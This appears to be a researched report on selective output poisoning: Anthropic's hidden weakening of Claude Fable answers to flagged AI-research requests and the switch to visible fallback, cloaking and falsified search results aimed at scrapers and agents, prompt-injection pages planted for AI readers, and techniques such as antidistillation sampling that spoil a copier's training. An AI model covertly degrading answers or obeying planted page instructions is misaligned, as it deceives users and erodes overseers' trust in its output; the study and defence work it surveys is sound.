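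Some of the coverage gets the hidden limits wrong. WinBuzzer (2026) wrote that suspected distillation requests would now fall back visibly, implying that Anthropic had been secretly weakening answers to them. The original passage lists distillation attempts, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among the subjects where users would see the intervention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model, which the original passage explicitly ruled out. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* treats the limits as a plan that Anthropic dropped, but the current card refers to the version "we launched".

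Anthropic disclosed the policy in the card on the day of release, although words like "covert" and "secret" can also suggest that someone else had to expose it. Gizmodo credited the company with being upfront there. But the disclosure was one paragraph in 319 pages, and users could learn from it only that some answers would be weaker, not which ones. The practice still counts as selective output poisoning because flagged users got no notice with the answer itself.

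### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic's main reason for having any limit was that Fable might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though the company admits in the card that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. A spokesperson also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards prevent Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising foreign adversaries' chips. Anthropic's terms of service already ban using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that terms alone would do little to stop those most willing to break them.

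None of this requires secrecy, but the developer account gave a reason for it in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust before release, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

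The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a notice helps a user find the trigger just as a refusal does. Suppose one sentence in a 64-sentence prompt sets off the classifier. If every flagged request produces a notice, the user can send half the sentences, check for the notice, and keep halving until they find the sentence, which takes six requests, and then reword it. Because a visible classifier is easier to probe, it has to cover a wider area around the forbidden subject, so it catches more innocent requests. Mowshowitz cites a user who claimed that Fable would help with his research as long as he kept writing "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". He suspects such claims are mostly jokes, but a determined rival could actually use this method.

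Several critics objected specifically to the limits being hidden. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile" and argued that it strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

For a researcher, a weakened answer can be worse than a refusal. A student might ask Fable to write code for two ways of training a model across many machines, and the classifier might flag only the second request. If the weakened code ran slowly, she could conclude that the second method was inferior and publish that mistake in a paper, whereas a refusal would only have delayed her by an afternoon. Hidden limits could also distort benchmarks such as FrontierSWE, which includes tasks like designing new training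 optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model as it learns. The model would look less capable than it is, and the testers would have no reason to discard the result. Commercial customers would be paying more than the price of Opus 4.8 for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

The weakening also harms customers whose requests Anthropic never altered, because they can no longer assume that a bad answer is an ordinary mistake. Suppose that 5% of Fable's normal answers about training systems are bad, and that every weakened answer is bad. If 0.03% of a customer's requests are weakened, the chance that a given bad answer is a weakened one is about 0.6%. If 30% are weakened, it is about 90%. Customers could not tell which group they were in. Anthropic had already lost some trust earlier in the year, when, Goldman reports, developers complained that quiet changes to its coding tool,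 Claude Code, had made it worse.

Mowshowitz thinks this suspicion outweighs the benefit of a narrow safeguard. In his view, a visible downgrade in ten times as many cases would disrupt less work than a hidden one that a large share of customers worried about. He is otherwise fairly sympathetic to Anthropic, and points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. But such training affects everyone who asks the same question, so a tester can publish what they find and other users can rely on it. When a limit depends on a hidden classifier, a good answer to one customer is weak evidence that the next customer will get one too.

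Other critics would have objected even if the limit had been disclosed. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research itself and let everyone else have it. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a start-up that works on open models, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked about a model that becomes "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic apologised for making the limit invisible but has never conceded that the limit itself was wrong. It maintains that the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work is unaffected.

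The case for secrecy was also weaker in practice because Anthropic had announced the policy. A rival laboratory that seriously planned to use Fable would probably read the system card, see that its work was on the list and choose another model, and Anthropic might have been content with that. But the people most likely to rely on weakened answers unknowingly were those who hadn't read the card, and many of them would have been honest customers.

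### Alignment and welfare under the first version

The first edition of the card had a footnote about the alignment of models running under the hidden limits, meaning whether they still behaved as their developer intended. Anthropic removed it on 11 June as no longer relevant, and the changelog gives its subject but not its conclusion. The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because operators would probably notice inexplicable actions or see signs in the model's visible reasoning. Hidden limits would make these signs harder to interpret, because a developer who saw Fable do strangely poor work on a training system would not know whether the model was misaligned or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

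The card still describes two concerns about the model's welfare. First, during development, early prototypes of the limits caused repeated failures in Mythos 5's reasoning and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company then monitored outward signs of distress and the model's internal activations, and reports that the launched version caused no increase. Second, the limits might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The model prefers the visible version but still has some concerns about it.

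The prototypes show that crude interference with a model's abilities can disrupt its reasoning in ways that a user who can read the reasoning might notice. Anthropic evidently reduced these symptoms before launch, so a client can't count on seeing them.

### How much weaker the answers were, and whether users had a right to know

Anthropic's two percentages are estimates of how often the limits would apply, not of how much worse the answers would be. Neither Goldman nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that anyone outside the company measured the effect on answers. Outsiders had little time to do so before Anthropic changed course, and the test would have been difficult because they would have had to work out which requests the classifier had flagged and then separate the weakening from ordinary variation. At the usual statistical standards, it takes about 300 tasks with the limits and 300 without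 them to show reliably that a success rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. Now that Anthropic has replaced the limits, outsiders can't run this test on the public model. Without a measurement, it is impossible to say whether "sabotage" or "still respond helpfully" was the more accurate description.

The two Fortune reporters also cite no law that required Anthropic to tell users when it had weakened an answer. The dispute was mostly about trust. Mowshowitz considers it legally reasonable for the company to stop customers from using its product to build competing models. But that doesn't settle whether a provider may accept payment for a forbidden request and then deliberately answer it badly. Consumer law in many countries forbids businesses from misleading customers by omitting important facts, and lawyers could argue either way about whether one paragraph in the system card was enough disclosure.

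### Visible fallback as a remedy

Under the replacement, what a client sees depends on how it reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. A program that uses the standard API gets a refusal with a reason category. The program's developer can write code to handle the refusal or opt in to an automatic fallback, which the API records in its response. In some other Anthropic products, the fallback is always on, and the software logs an event each time it is used.

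The notice works well for a person in a chat window, but an automated client benefits only if its developer has written code to look for it. Claude Code, for example, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, testers had to search the logs to separate Fable's answers from Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic's own benchmark results show how much a tester could miss. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding and command-line tasks, a safeguard intervened in 20.9% of Fable's runs and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A tester who overlooked the log entries would mistake the 84.3% for a single model's score. The switch can also come late. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410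 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

As Anthropic had warned, making the limits visible leads to more false positives. Mowshowitz estimates that Fable's safeguards together flag about 5% of ordinary requests. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.03% for the hidden limits, because it also covers biology and cybersecurity. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic later introduced a new classifier and acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The classifiers also reduce customers' privacy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run them, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. It also reports that Microsoft restricts internal use of the model for this reason.

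In return, Anthropic can again receive the complaints that a service loses when it alters answers silently. It invites them through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API users. Anthropic says it uses these complaints to tune the classifiers.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. Mowshowitz replied to complaints about the downgrades that if Anthropic had not offered Fable with safeguards, it would have offered Opus 4.8 for every request, not Fable without safeguards. Customers still depend on Anthropic to send the notice every time, because a secretly weakened answer would look the same as an unaltered one.

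## False pages for automated readers

An agent may get false information from the websites and search engines it reads, even when its model provider gives it honest answers. A website can show different content at the same web address depending on who appears to be visiting. This is called cloaking. It began as a way to deceive search engines, and site owners can now use it on language-model agents.

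### Cloaking in search spam

Search engines depend on crawlers, programs that collect pages for the index. Pages stuffed with popular search terms used to rank well, but they put people off, so some site owners gave those pages to crawlers and different ones to everyone else. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term for this practice, "cloaking", back to at least 1999.

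In one of the researchers' examples, from May 2011, a Google search for "bethenney frankel twitter" returned a page whose preview showed text and pictures about the celebrity. Anyone who clicked on it from a Windows computer landed on a fake antivirus scam. When the researchers labelled their own request as coming from Google's crawler, the site detected that their network address didn't belong to Google and sent them to its harmless front page.

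A cloaking site can tell its visitors apart by their network address or by their user agent, a label each browser or crawler sends to identify itself. It can also check whether a visitor arrived by clicking on a search result. Some sites keep track of their visitors and show the scam only on the first visit, so anyone who comes back to investigate finds nothing wrong.

Between March and August 2011, the researchers' own crawler, Dagger, visited more than 47 million search results from Google, Yahoo and Bing. It fetched each page once as a person who had clicked on the result and once as Google's crawler, and then narrowed down the suspects in three steps:

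1. It discarded pages whose two versions had nearly the same text, which removed almost 90% of them.
2. It compared the person's version with the snippet, the excerpt that appears under a search result. The snippet comes from the page the search engine's real crawler received, so Dagger dropped pages where the two matched well.
3. It compared the layout of the two versions, because the text of a blog changes often but its structure rarely does.

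Cloaked pages made up 9.4% of Google's results for pharmaceutical searches and 61% of its results for "viagra 50mg canada", but only about 1% for trending topics.

Many of these sites checked network addresses, which Dagger couldn't fake, but Dagger could still detect them. Scammers earn money only when ordinary visitors see the scam, so the sites sent Dagger the scam page whenever it posed as a person. When it posed as a crawler, whatever they sent differed from that page.

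### Cloaking aimed at agents

An agent can't rely on this weakness, because a site designed to deceive agents shows them the false page and shows people the true one. The agent would have to pass for a person to see both versions.

*A Whole New World* (Shaked Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attack in which a site recognises an agent by its fingerprint and sends it a page that looks identical to the normal one but contains hidden instructions, for instance to hand over the user's data. Zychlinski called the result a "parallel-poisoned web". The attack combines cloaking with prompt injection. A security scanner that doesn't look like an agent gets the harmless page, so it reports no problem.

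The security company SPLX demonstrated a simpler version in October 2025 under the name "AI-targeted cloaking". Its test site checked only the user agent. Human visitors saw the portfolio of an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane, while AI tools received a page that described her as a notorious saboteur and repeated this description in their answers. The page needed no hidden instructions because the tools treated its text as fact. Both demonstrations used sites that the researchers had made, so they do not show how common such pages are.

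A client could expose SPLX's false page by fetching the same URL again with an ordinary browser's user-agent string. This would probably fail against a site that checks the client's whole fingerprint.

Website owners also use false pages defensively. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth uses links that people can't see to lead crawlers into a maze of machine-written pages. A visitor that goes several links deep is almost certainly a program, so the maze also improves Cloudflare's detector. Cloudflare bases the pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, but a crawler that stores them still ends up with a false record of what the website contains.

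*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a paper by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, applies deception to agents that break into computers. The defender plants text in places an intruder is likely to read. Some of it hides valuable files from the model, some acts as bait that reveals the intruder, and some sends the agent on useless tasks. In tests on deliberately vulnerable practice machines, such traps could stop attacking agents. This kind of deception has an advantage over a scoring detector because the bait's location largely separates intruders from honest visitors, who have little reason to open a planted password file.

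### Google's results pages in autumn 2026

The largest reported case involves Google. Firms called rank trackers run the same searches every day to tell website owners where their sites appear. AI companies also collect search results in bulk so that their models can look things up before answering. *Poisoned SERPs* (Kazlauskas, 2026) lists three earlier changes by Google that made collection harder or more expensive but left the collected data correct. In January 2025 Google began to require that clients run the page's code, in September 2025 it withdrew a setting that returned 100 results at once, and in July 2026 it started testing redirect links.

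According to AdExchanger's *Google Is Feeding Bad Data To Rival Scrapers*, Google has also sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped Google results, and filed a new case after a court dismissed the first in August.

On 13 September 2026, requests from the tracking firm Nozzle began to fail in large numbers. A week later, some of the requests that succeeded returned complete, normal-looking pages listing the wrong websites. Nozzle calls these pages "poisoned". They peaked at about a quarter of Nozzle's results pages between 27 and 29 September, and from 1 October they made up 5% to 11% each day.

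Nozzle published its study on 10 October. Kazlauskas, whose article appeared on the website of the scraping company Decodo, describes how it decided which pages to count:

1. It took every search phrase with at least five readings between 20 August and 9 September, before the trouble began.
2. It called a website "usual" for a phrase if the site was in the top ten in at least 60% of those readings.
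3. It marked a later page as suspect if fewer than half of the usual sites appeared anywhere in the results.
4. It counted the page as poisoned only if the usual sites came back on a later reading.

For example, if a phrase has eight usual sites, a page is suspect if it contains three of them but not if it contains four. The last step is meant to exclude real changes, since a site that has truly lost its ranking is unlikely to regain it within a few days.

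Nozzle had collected 27.5 million results pages in 49 countries since 13 September, of which 17.8 million had enough history to judge. It classed 8.0% of those, or about 1.4 million pages, as poisoned. At the earlier period's rate of 0.17%, about 30,000 would have been poisoned.

On 21 October Nozzle revised the study, and the figure rose from 8.0% to 8.7%. Search Engine Journal reports that the new count covers first pages up to 21 October and no longer requires the usual sites to return. Dropping this requirement can only add pages to the count, and some of them may show real and lasting changes in ranking. The period also became 12 days longer, so the effect of the new definition can't be measured from the rise alone. The original figure is safer for comparison with the period before because its definition is stricter.

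### What the altered pages contained

The table compares normal pages with those that Nozzle classed as poisoned in its first analysis. The figures come from Kazlauskas, except those in the Reddit row, which come from DonanımHaber's *Google arama sonuçlarını kasıtlı olarak zehirliyor*.

| Measure | Normal pages | Altered pages |
|---|---|---|
| Websites kept from the previous reading | 88.5% | 20.7% |
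| A customer's site missing from the top ten | 2.7% | 58.6% |
| Reddit in the top ten | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| Foreign country's domain on a US search | 6.1% | 14.2% |
| AI Overview (Google's machine-written summary) shown | 54.2% | 34.9% |
| Block of images shown | 23.0% | 44.2% |
| Advertisements kept from the previous reading | 70.6% | 83.7% |

Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram and Quora also appeared more often, and YouTube and Yelp less often. These pages listed real websites, but the wrong ones for the search. No single difference is enough to identify an altered page, because many normal pages also feature Reddit or lack an AI Overview.

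The rate varied by subject and country. In the United States, it was 15.9% for legal searches and reached 51.3% on 27 September. For searches for a particular brand, it was 5.3%. The United Kingdom had one of the lowest rates of any country, at 3.0%.

The trackers later found pages where some results matched only one word of the search, which Nozzle treats as a separate fault. Search Engine Journal's *Rank Trackers Find Google Results About One Word Of A Query* gives the example of "business bank line of credit". The first nine results were banks and lenders, but the second page listed music videos, the messaging app LINE and the Line Hotel. SE Ranking, which tracks 10,000 phrases in the United States, found unrelated results for 0.09% of them on 16 September and 57.3% the next day. The unrelated results almost always started at position nine or lower, so someone who glanced only at the top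 of the page would have missed them.

### Whether Google did this on purpose

Google has not confirmed that it sends false results to anyone. According to Search Engine Journal, it has said only that its technical measures aim to curb abusive behaviour. The firms that measured the altered pages sell rank tracking, so they had a reason to blame Google when their products started giving wrong answers. But reporting the problem also meant telling customers that they had paid for bad data, which gave the firms a reason to keep quiet.

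Several firms found similar rates. DemandSphere put false results at about 11% of its daily pages, SEOmonitor at about 8%, and Ahrefs at between 5% and 20%, depending on who supplied the data. The firms used different definitions, and none cites an independent test.

The best evidence that Google treats some clients differently comes from Nozzle's collection routes. From 30 September to 9 October, between 1% and 7% of the pages from one route were altered, compared with 9% to 30% from another on the same days. A general change in Google's rankings would have affected both routes. The gap suggests that the result depended on how the request reached Google, though the two routes may also have carried different searches.

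Even so, different treatment doesn't prove deliberate falsification, and at least four other explanations could account for part of the pattern. First, Google was rolling out a spam update from 24 September to 8 October, so some sites really did move in the results. The update can't explain the pages that appeared before it, and requiring the usual sites to return should exclude most lasting changes.

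Second, some trackers may have changed how they connected after Google began blocking them. If a request for American results comes through a connection in another country, Google may reasonably return foreign websites. That could explain some of the foreign domains, but it hardly explains the Line Hotel.

Third, Google may have been saving money. *Google Is Fighting SERP Tracking. AI Agents May Make It Worse*, in Search Engine Journal, points out that AI-written results cost more to produce than ordinary ones, and quotes Cloudflare's figure that daily requests from AI agents on its network grew by more than 1,700% in a year. A search engine under that load might give suspected programs a cheaper page from a less careful search. This would fit the missing AI Overviews and the shorter lists of results. It fits less well with a search for "easy strawberry jam" on 30 September, for which Google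 still wrote an AI Overview with a jam recipe but returned ordinary results about the word "easy", including the television series of that name. If Google did send cheaper pages only to clients it suspected, without telling them, that would still be selective output poisoning, even if the motive was to save money.

The fourth possibility is a fault. Nozzle saw brief spikes of the one-word pattern as early as March, months before the blocking began. These could have been trials of a new defence, but they could equally have been errors in a part of the search engine that Google was rebuilding.

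Those who think the false pages are deliberate disagree about the target. Nozzle thinks Google wants to stop AI companies from using its results and is affecting rank trackers by accident. Search Engine Roundtable agrees and names SerpApi as a likely target. Search Engine Journal suggests that Google may also want to prevent others from distilling its search results. Google's threat researchers wrote on 8 September, five days before Nozzle's requests began to fail, that the company had ways to "lower the utility" of distillation campaigns. But they were writing about attacks on AI models, and their reports don't mention search results.

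A 2025 Google job advertisement is even weaker evidence. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Hiring An Anti-Scraping Engineering Analyst* reported that Google wanted an analyst to help design defences against search scrapers and study how those defences affected both scrapers and real users. The advertisement confirms that Google was working on the problem, but the defences could just as well be better blocking as false pages.

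### How the trackers check their results

The trackers can't tell a false page by looking at it, so they compare it with what the same search returned before. AccuRanker describes the procedure in most detail:

1. It discards unusually short results pages and fetches them again.
2. It compares the websites on the first page with those that were there on at least two of the previous three days.
3. If fewer than half are still there, it fetches the page again in a new browser session.
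4. If the second page shows the same new websites, it accepts the change as real.

Comparing the page with those from several days helps because yesterday's page may also have been false, and using a new session helps in case Google has flagged the old one.

Nozzle's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a repeat helps. About 80% of the alterations it saw lasted for one reading, 15% for two and 5% for three or more. Suppose 8% of a tracker's readings are false. If it repeats each suspicious reading once and accepts the change only if it persists, it still accepts about 20% of the false ones:

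0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016, or 1.6% of all readings

A second repeat would leave 5% of them, or 0.4% of all readings. The first repeat adds only about eight requests per hundred.

The estimate may be too optimistic, because Nozzle's figures describe successive readings in its normal schedule, and a tracker that tries again a few seconds later may well get another false page. False readings also tend to cluster. 20% of them are followed by another, but only 8% would be if each reading had an independent 8% chance of being false. The tracker should therefore repeat the search over a different route as well as at a different time. In AccuRanker's procedure, the second page must also contain the same new websites, so two unrelated false pages shouldn't confirm each other.

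SEOmonitor's experience shows why the trackers came to rely on past results. Its earlier check looked for signs of false pages and kept wrong data out until 8 October. From about 9 October, many false pages no longer had those signs, and roughly 10% of the phrases it monitors had problems. On 13 October, it switched to comparing each result with the phrase's own history. Google may have altered the pages to get past such filters, or the signs may have disappeared for an unrelated reason.

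AccuRanker also checks its stored data for days when the first page had little in common with that of either the day before or the day after. In a sample of its phrases, it flagged 30.2% of desktop readings on 25 September and 0.58% on 17 October. AccuRanker's own filters probably explain part of the drop, because the sample came from data it had already decided to keep.

Repeated checks also delay reports of real ranking drops. After an unusually large drop, SEOmonitor may keep displaying a site's old position for up to two daily updates while it checks whether the drop persists. The site's owner can check sooner in Search Console, where Google reports how often its users saw and clicked on the site. This is a useful second source because it doesn't depend on scraping, although it also comes from Google.

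### When history can't help

A service can compare a page with earlier results for the same search only if it has enough of them. Nozzle could not judge 9.7 million of its 27.5 million pages, about 35%, because it had too few earlier readings. AccuRanker lacks enough history for about one desktop page in 20 and one mobile page in 12. AccuRanker's service for programmers, AccuSERP, can't make the comparison because it returns the page for a single search and keeps no record of what that search normally produces. Instead, it tries to use browser sessions that have recently received good pages. In October a SerpApi customer asked for a warning field on bad results, because without one every program that used the results had to check them itself.

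The method is also less reliable for news. On the day of an election or an earthquake, the usual websites ought to disappear from the first page, so a tracker that requires them will reject the correct results. Repeating the search helps only if Google doesn't send the same false page twice.

The trackers' test also misses small changes. A page passes if it replaces four of the ten usual websites, or if it keeps all ten and reverses their order. AccuRanker's check covers the first page of results, and the company has since acknowledged that later pages have the one-word problem. Nozzle found dropped words on 12.6% of second pages but only 2.2% of first pages, so a check that stops after the first page would miss most of them.

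Agents are worse off than rank trackers in this respect. A rank tracker repeats the same searches every day, while an agent usually runs each search once, for one user, and runs many searches for a single task. If each search had an independent 8% chance of returning a false page, an agent that ran ten searches would have a 57% chance of receiving at least one false page. The chance would be about 10% on a route with a 1% rate and 97% on one with a 30% rate. However, Nozzle measured only its own requests, so its data don't show how often AI companies' agents received such pages.

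### What a model does with falsified sources

A false page harms the user only if the model relies on it. Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, tested this on two models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and an early Gemini. The models answered questions using outside services for weather, Wikipedia articles and news. Before each service's reply reached the model, the researchers deleted a key fact, inserted a false one or replaced the true fact with a false one.

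Replacing the fact succeeded for about 90% to 93% of the weather questions, 70% to 84% of the news questions and 64% to 74% of those that relied on Wikipedia. Inserting false names into news reports worked only 8% to 12% of the time, probably because the true names were still there. Deleting the fact was about as damaging as replacing it, and more damaging for news. When the researchers removed the relevant information for a question about when cinemas showed cartoons, the model answered that they had done so since their inception, which sounds like an answer but gives no date.

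Absurd changes did not always alter the models' answers. One model, given the claim that midlife crises occur between the ages of 1 and 60, still answered 40 to 60. Zhao and colleagues expected that changing a temperature by a few degrees would succeed where a random number would fail, and that models with better reasoning would be misled less often. Today's models reason far better than either of the two in the study. But reasoning can only expose a falsehood that conflicts with other information the model has, so it would not expose a plausible but false price for tomorrow's flight.

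Newer research suggests that agents are still easy to mislead. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University found that 13 words planted on a site such as Reddit or Quora could fairly consistently make research agents produce spam or scam content, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Such sites show the planted text to every visitor, so this is not selective output poisoning, but it could make selective poisoning worse. Reddit and Quora appear more often on Google's altered pages, so an agent that receives one is more likely to read a site where anyone can plant text.

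The user may have no sign that anything went wrong. In *The AI Slop Loop*, lilyraynyc (2026) describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news about search and receiving details of a nonexistent Google update called "Perspective". She recognised the mistake at once because she follows Google's updates and knew that the company had stopped naming them years ago, but a user without that knowledge would probably have believed the answer.

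Models also misreport genuine sources, so a false answer is not evidence of a falsified source either. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims in the AI Overviews against the pages they cited (WashU, 2026). About 11% of the claims lacked support in those pages or contradicted them, although the cited websites were on average more credible than the ordinary search results. A client would have to subtract such errors before blaming a website or search engine for the rest.

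Auditors who collect data by running searches in bulk face a similar problem. The WashU team found AI Overviews on 13.7% of its searches. If it had repeated the work in late September and Google had treated the team as it treated Nozzle, the team would probably have recorded fewer overviews than people were seeing.

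## Answers that spoil the training of a copy

A false web page does harm when somebody relies on it, but a copier may never read the answers it collects, because it wants them only to train a student model. Several research groups have tried to exploit this difference by producing answers that are still useful to a reader but make a student model worse when it trains on them.

The idea is plausible for language models because readers and student models use different parts of an answer. Someone who asks what eight paintings cost at $60 each mostly wants the total, $480. A student model learns from every token, including the reasoning that leads to the total. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each token in the teacher model's answer more probable. A provider could therefore alter only the reasoning, which researchers call the reasoning trace, and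 leave the total unchanged.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set two conditions for success. A student model trained on the altered answers must score much lower on a test than one trained on the originals, and the teacher model's own score must hardly fall. Both conditions are about averages, so a method can meet them and still give some users bad answers. Neither condition specifies who receives the altered answers, and the practice is selective output poisoning only if the service sends them to flagged clients alone.

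### Misleading the copier of a classifier

Researchers first tried this on classifiers, the kind of model that PRADA was meant to protect. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, started from the observation that copiers often lack the right pictures. To copy a model that names dog breeds, a copier might send it pictures of cats and record the probabilities that come back. The model is usually unsure about such pictures, and the defence uses that uncertainty as its detector. The service returns

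(1 − a)·f(x) + a·g(x), where a = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(m − t)))

Here f(x) is the true model's set of probabilities for picture x, and g(x) is the set from a second model that the service has trained to be wrong. The number m is the highest probability the true model gives to any label, and t is the threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the switch between the two models abrupt. With t at 0.9, the true model contributes 99.3% of the answer when m is 0.905, but only 0.7% when m is 0.895.

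On a task with 17 kinds of flower, a copy trained on these answers was right only 14.3% of the time. At this setting, the defense also lowered accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to about 91%. The additional errors were probably on pictures that the undefended model would have labeled correctly but with low confidence, such as a wilted flower photographed at dusk. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report milder results, in which the copy's accuracy fell by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5%.

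The defence depends on copiers having unsuitable pictures. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, doubted that this holds in practice and tested copiers whose pictures showed the same kinds of object as the target model's. On a task with ten labels, adaptive misinformation raised the copy's error rate only to 10.4%, compared with 9.8% for random noise that harmed honest users just as much. The difference was somewhat larger on bird species, at 53.8% against 48.5%.

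Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, used no detector and altered every answer. Their method shifts the probabilities, up to a fixed limit, to turn the student's next training step as far as possible from its proper direction. Suppose a new student gives cat, dog and fox a probability of one third each, and the true answer for a picture is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training changes the student's score for each label in proportion to the gap between the answer and the student's own probability, so the scores change by +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. If the service returns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 instead, the changes are +0.17, −0.23 and +0.07. This turns the training step by about 70 degrees, so that it mainly lowers the score for dog instead of fox. A user who wants only the top label still gets "cat".

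The service can't see the copier's student model, so it does this calculation on a stand-in model. The method cut the accuracy of copies by 30% to 53% on handwritten digits and by 13% to 28% on bird species, while the service lost 1% to 2% of its own accuracy. Because the method treats each answer separately, a copier gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

Orekondy and colleagues also found that earlier defences, which blurred the probabilities but kept the top label, barely hindered copying. A copier could ignore the probabilities and train on the labels alone. This lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2% on one task with ten labels, but by 23.4% on bird species. The same problem arises with language models, because a correct answer is good training data whatever surrounds it.

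Prediction poisoning also required a lot of computation, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the amount grows with the number of labels. A language model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at every step, so a provider would need a less computationally demanding way to find which ones harm a student model.

### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate answers that spoil the training of a copy. The method changes how the software picks each next token from the teacher, the model being copied, without changing the teacher itself.

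1. The provider chooses a small open model as a stand-in for the unknown student, along with a set of problems and solutions. It measures how badly the stand-in predicts the solutions. This measure is the loss, L.
2. It calculates the gradient ∇L once. The gradient shows how fast the loss would rise with a small change in each of the stand-in's weights.
3. It saves a second copy of the stand-in whose weights it has moved a tiny distance ε along the gradient. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
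4. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider runs both copies on the text so far. For every candidate token v, it computes how much more the worse copy favours that token:

Δ(v) = [log p(v; worse copy) − log p(v; original copy)] / ε

5. It adds this term, multiplied by a strength setting λ, to the teacher's own log-probability and picks the next token according to the adjusted scores:

score(v) = log p(v; teacher) / T + λΔ(v)

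T is the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random as it rises. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary sampling.

The aim is to favour tokens that would raise a student's loss if it trained on them. Training on v moves the student's weights a small distance η along the gradient of log p(v), which changes the loss by about

η · ∇L · ∇log p(v)

To calculate the product of the two gradients directly, the provider would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But this product is also the rate at which log p(v) changes when the weights move along ∇L, so the provider can estimate it for all tokens at once by comparing the two saved copies. This requires two extra runs of a small model for each token the teacher writes.

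The method can damage reasoning before it damages facts. Suppose the teacher, at a temperature of 1, could start its next sentence with "So" (0.6), "Wait" (0.3) or some other word (0.1). If λΔ is −0.5 for "So", +0.5 for "Wait" and 0 for the rest, the probabilities become about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, which makes "Wait" the most likely choice. If λΔ is instead −0.5 for "Canberra" (0.97) and +0.5 for "Sydney" (0.02), the probability of "Canberra" only falls to about 0.93. The teacher is still nearly always right about the capital, though an answer with many such facts will contain more errors.

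### What it cost the teacher and the student

Savani and colleagues tested the method on maths problems, with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student and stand-in of about 3 billion each. The student and stand-in came from different model families, so the result did not depend on the provider correctly guessing the copier's model. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still solve 70% of the problems, while its traces left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. When the researchers raised the temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did as badly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in relative terms, with a loss of about 20% for the teacher accompanying a loss of about 40% for the student.

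A teacher that loses a fifth of its accuracy is a noticeably worse product, and accuracy does not measure the quality of its reasoning. At one setting of λ, where the teacher scored 82%, a sample trace reads normally apart from slips such as "1000 minus 95" in a sum about $100. With λ 44% higher, where the teacher scored 70.8%, another trace begins with a string of unrelated words, mostly "fiber", followed by an apology for being unable to help with sales of paintings, but still reaches the correct total of $1,200.

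These are single examples, but they come from roughly the strength at which the student fell below its starting point. A person who opened the trace would see at once that something was wrong, so the alteration is hardly silent at this strength, although a program that keeps only the final figure might miss it. For this reason, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the teacher's traces are still fluent and usable, as well as whether its answers are accurate.

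### Building the defence into the teacher

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, trained the teacher to write the harmful traces itself. They changed only its last layer, which scores each token. The training kept the usual aim of giving correct text across the whole answer. It also pushed the teacher's probabilities away from those of a stand-in student, but only in the reasoning and not in the final answer.

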